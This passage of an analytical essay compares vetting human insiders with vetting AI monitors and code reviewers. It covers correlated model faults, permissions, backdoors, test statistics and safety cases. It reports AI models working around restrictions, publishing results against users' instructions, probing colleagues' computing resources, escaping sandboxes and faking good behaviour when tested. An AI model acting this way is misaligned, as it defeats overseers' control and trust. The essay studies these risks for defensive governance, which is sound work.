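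The biggest difference between AI systems and staff is that AI systems can be copies of one model, which share its faults. In the earlier example of 20 people who could copy the model weights, requiring two of them to act together cut the chance of a theft from about 3.9% to 0.07%. If 20 copies of one model do the job instead, and one model in 500 has a fault that would lead it to release the weights improperly, the chance that any copy is faulty falls to 0.2%, because either all the copies have the fault or none do. Requiring a second copy's approval therefore adds no protection, and the chance of failure stays at 0.2%, nearly three times the 0.07% for people under the same rule.

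Shared faults also weaken monitoring. Three copies of Heron that overlook the same steps are no better than one, because they can't catch each other's misses as independent reviewers often can. Using models from different vendors should help, but Martin and Mercer give no figures for how much, and models trained on similar internet material may miss some of the same things.

### Permissions and provenance

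Access exposure applies to models with little change. The company grades Heron's role by its permissions, as it would a person's. Heron needs permission to read records of the agents' actions and to pause an agent, but not to edit those records, change its own instructions or access the weights. The company also has to consider how much information Heron can access, because Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to have access to far more on average than human staff do.

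A model's permissions can grow over time, as an employee's do. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI system persuading a manager that it can't do its job without wider access. The claim may be true, and a deadline gives the manager another reason to agree. The company could require someone outside the project to approve every extension of access, and make each extension expire when the task ends. A model is easier to manage than an employee in one respect, because a copy of Heron that keeps no memory between sessions takes nothing to the next one, while an employee who changes jobs remembers what she has read.

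Vetting changes more because Heron has no former employers to call. Martin and Mercer suggest treating its model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results, like a CV. Like a CV, it is written by someone who wants the candidate to succeed. They also imagine a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute keeping records of AI systems' wrongdoing, which would serve as a criminal record.

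A model's origin, meaning where it was designed and trained, has been compared to an applicant's nationality and education. A company could therefore bar all models from a particular country, and the earlier arguments about excluding whole classes of applicants would partly apply. Origin shows who had the opportunity to tamper with a model, and testing may not reveal what they did, since researchers have built models whose hidden bad behaviour survived safety training. That is a better reason for exclusion than most of the reasons given for excluding people. But origin is a poor guide to a model that someone in the company's own country has since retrained or manipulated.

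If the company trained Heron itself, it can know more about Heron's past than about Inês's, because it can keep the training data, the instructions and every intermediate version. This record is useful only if someone can interpret it, and nobody can yet predict how a model will behave from its training data.

Behavioural testing can make up for some of this. Testers can give Heron an apparently unwatched chance to break a rule, then repeat the test thousands of times with small changes. Testing Inês that often would exhaust her patience and probably her goodwill. Martin and Mercer note that language models are "endlessly patient" and that automated tests run quickly.

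Passing thousands of tests doesn't rule out regular failures in use. If Heron breaks no rule in *n* independent tests, the company can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is three in 10,000. The company's agents take 240,000 risky steps a month, so Heron could still fail about 72 times a month. To be similarly confident of an average below one failure a month, the company would need about 720,000 clean tests. Unlike a person, a model can feasibly take that many tests, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work.

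### Error rates and long runs

Competence is the easiest criterion to apply to AI systems. The company can give Heron the same test as Ruth and Marek. The test should use records from the company's own agents, because a high score on a general coding benchmark does not show how often Heron would miss a harmful step in this company's systems.

Published figures on AI reviewers often omit the most important number, the share of bugs the reviewer missed. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect, which shows that they rarely disagreed with what it found. But a reviewer that reported only one obvious bug in every hundred would do just as well on this measure. Anthropic also reports that 54% of code changes now receive substantive comments, up from 16%, but this measures activity rather than accuracy. Planting known bugs in a sample of changes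 and counting how many the reviewer finds would give an estimate of the share it misses.

For AI candidates, the demand criterion becomes reliability over long runs. Heron does not get bored or need a break after 20 minutes, but small risks add up. If *p* is the chance of a serious fault at each step and faults are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is one in 10,000, Heron has a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without a serious fault, but only a 37% chance of completing 10,000.

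The risk at each step may also rise as a run continues. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It says that training its model specifically to remember them kept the model's behaviour aligned for longer. Another possible remedy is to end Heron's session every few hours and start a new one with the full instructions, though tests would have to show whether this works and whether Heron loses track of a slow-moving problem.

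Figures on how long a model can work are easy to misread when assessing it for these roles. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR's main measure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. This is good evidence of ability, but a monitor needs to succeed far more often than that.

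### Passing the test and failing at work

Heron could do well on every test and still behave badly in the role, for example if the tests are too short. A ten-minute test can't distinguish a model that gives up after ten minutes at a barrier from one that would keep trying for an hour. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually stopped at such barriers, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way through.

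Tests that judge actions one at a time can also miss the purpose of the whole series. Reading a file, copying part of it and sending a message may each be permissible, even if together they leak a secret. A grader has the same difficulty with permissions that are harmless separately. OpenAI concluded that its monitor had to consider the whole run as well as each action.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers measure how well a model can tell an evaluation from real use, and warns that some models have faked good behaviour. Marek might also be more careful in an exam. The company can plant errors in both Marek's and Heron's live work, but a more capable model may be better at recognising that they were planted, which would make a clean record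 weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

The last reason is that the model in use may no longer be the one that passed. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade can change a system's behaviour and may receive less scrutiny than the original. Even without an upgrade, well-meaning developers can gradually alter the system's instructions until it behaves differently. The company should record exactly which version of the model, instructions and tools it tested, and treat approval as applying to that combination.

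### OpenAI suspends a model and lets it back

OpenAI's account, dated 20 July 2026, is the most detailed public description of a company withdrawing access from its own model. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had recently announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it repeatedly worked around restrictions to complete its tasks. In one case it published results on a public website even though its users had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

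OpenAI paused internal access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It built a monitor that follows the whole run, alerts the user and can pause the run, and it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

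The sequence resembles Inês's suspension, which ended when the company cleared her and restored her access. But OpenAI changed its model during the suspension, so the candidate that returned was not quite the one it had removed. This is an advantage of models, since no employer can retrain away an employee's bad habits in a few weeks. It also makes the model's earlier record, good or bad, less informative about its conduct after the change.

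The account is commendably candid, but the evidence for readmission is thin. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, and it tested the safeguards on the kind of failure it had designed them to catch. One lapse it classed as minor was the model's failed attempt, without a good reason, to enter other employees' computing resources. A company would probably suspend a weight custodian who did that. OpenAI also investigated and judged the case itself while wanting the model back at work, and it does not mention an outside review.

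The new arrangement also has a weakness. When the monitor pauses a run, the user examines it and decides whether to continue. The user may have waited two days for the result, so they have the same reason to let the run continue as a product manager with a release date. Someone who does not need the result should make the decision for the most serious alarms.

OpenAI had more problems after it restored one model's access. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a further pause to another escape on 20 September, from a restricted training environment. These events suggest that OpenAI's tests were still missing things, which supports its own conclusion that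 no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. They do not show that readmitting the earlier model was a mistake.

### Admitting each version on evidence

If the company considers Heron, it needs a way to combine all this evidence. Safety engineers use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a good case for using Heron as a monitor does little to show that it would be safe as an approver of code, where its mistakes would have different effects.

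Delaney and colleagues organise the case around three questions, which they also ask about human insiders: whether the model has the means to do harm unnoticed, whether it has a motive, and whether its permissions and monitoring leave it an opportunity. Arguments that a model lacks the means tend to fail as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, but these are also the hardest to support, as they are for people.

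They would require a new case if any of the three risks increased, or after a serious and unforeseen incident, but not for one new tool or a corrected bug. Since small changes can add up, they also want a report every three months. For a role like Heron's, the company can easily be stricter. It can keep the old version in the role while the new one judges the same steps without any authority, then compare their decisions. It could not compare past and present versions of a human employee like Marek in this way.

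The law mostly leaves these decisions to companies. As Delaney and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight, but sets no minimum standard for the plan. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must protect against insider threats, which expressly include sabotage by models. For the same reason, OpenAI has a governance framework that covers some internal deployments. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before using it internally, which is enough time for many automated tests but not for observing a run lasting several days.

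### Who approves the code

Companies' current rules on AI code review differ mainly over approval. Anthropic's reviewer comments on changes, but approving them is "still a human call". A team at Britain's Ministry of Justice treats comments from GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, as advisory and keeps its existing approval process.

GitHub used to bar Copilot from approving code changes but now allows it under certain conditions. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a project requires before it accepts a change. The option is off by default. Administrators can switch it on for particular projects and choose which files Copilot may approve, and any later edit to the change cancels the approval. GitHub announced no matching rule for updates to the model behind Copilot, though an update could alter its judgement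 on every project at once.

Requiring human approval can limit how much work gets done. The amount of code per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year, so if engineers review each other's work, each has about three times as much to read. By June 2026 human review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Elsewhere, people may not be reviewing at all. Amplifying, whose index tracks coding agents on public GitHub projects, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 accepted changes that agents had written. The sample is small and the index is still under development. Whoever asked for a change may also have read it informally.

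Suppose the imagined company makes 1,000 code changes a month, 300 to sensitive systems and 700 to others, and 2% of the changes in each group contain a serious defect. Human reviewers have time either to skim all 1,000, which catches 30% of the defects, or to read the 300 sensitive changes carefully, which catches 60% of the defects in those. Heron catches 50% of the defects in the changes it reviews, and its misses are independent of the human reviewers' misses.

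| Rule | Defects missed in sensitive code, out of 6 | Defects missed in routine code, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People skim everything; no AI review | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Heron comments on everything; people skim and approve everything | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Heron approves routine code alone; it comments on sensitive code, which people read carefully | 1.2 | 7 |

The second rule misses the fewest defects overall, and the third misses the fewest sensitive ones. If sensitive defects are much more harmful, the company should prefer the third rule, which GitHub's choice of files roughly allows. The second rule also depends on people continuing to read the code. If they just accept Heron's verdict, as the experiments on AI advice suggest they often might, the rule misses three sensitive defects and seven routine ones.

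### The final say over a release

Deciding whether to release a new model is a different kind of role from approving code. A company might make this decision ten times a year, and it can't fully reverse a release that has already helped someone build a weapon. Reserving the decision for people would take little of their time, even if they spent days on each release. The best argument for letting AI systems approve code is the shortage of human reviewers, and that hardly applies here.

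Evidence also accumulates too slowly to justify admission. The company could ask Heron for a recommendation before each release and compare it with what people decided and what happened next. If Heron made no mistakes in ten releases, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the same 95% confidence. Simulated releases would provide more cases, but the company would have to invent the dangers and might not think of all of them.

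Heron may also have the equivalent of a conflict of interest if the release is of its own next version or a model that shares its training. This could happen even if Heron doesn't want anything, because a fault that makes one model overlook a problem could make a related model overlook it too. Accountability is another reason to bar AI systems from the role, since Heron can't lose its job over a reckless release as a named executive can.

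Barring AI systems is also easier to defend than barring a class of people. Rejecting 196 suitable engineers wrongs them and may give them a claim under employment law. If the company rejects a suitable model, it mainly loses some useful work. The EU's AI Act already reserves the oversight of high-risk systems for natural persons.

A supporter of admission can answer that people are also fallible, and that executives who want to release a product may be worse judges than a well-tested model. This is a good argument for giving Heron a veto. Heron could delay a release until an independent person has examined its objection, but its approval could never replace a human's. A false alarm would then delay the release by a few days. If Heron missed a danger, the company would be no worse off than without it, provided people did not become less careful because Heron had raised no objection.

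Martin and Mercer point out that a system that is nearly always accurate can lead people to overlook its rare but serious errors. An executive who reads only Heron's summary of the safety tests has let Heron make much of the decision, regardless of the rule. She should see some of the raw results, chosen by someone other than Heron, and record her own view before she reads the recommendation.
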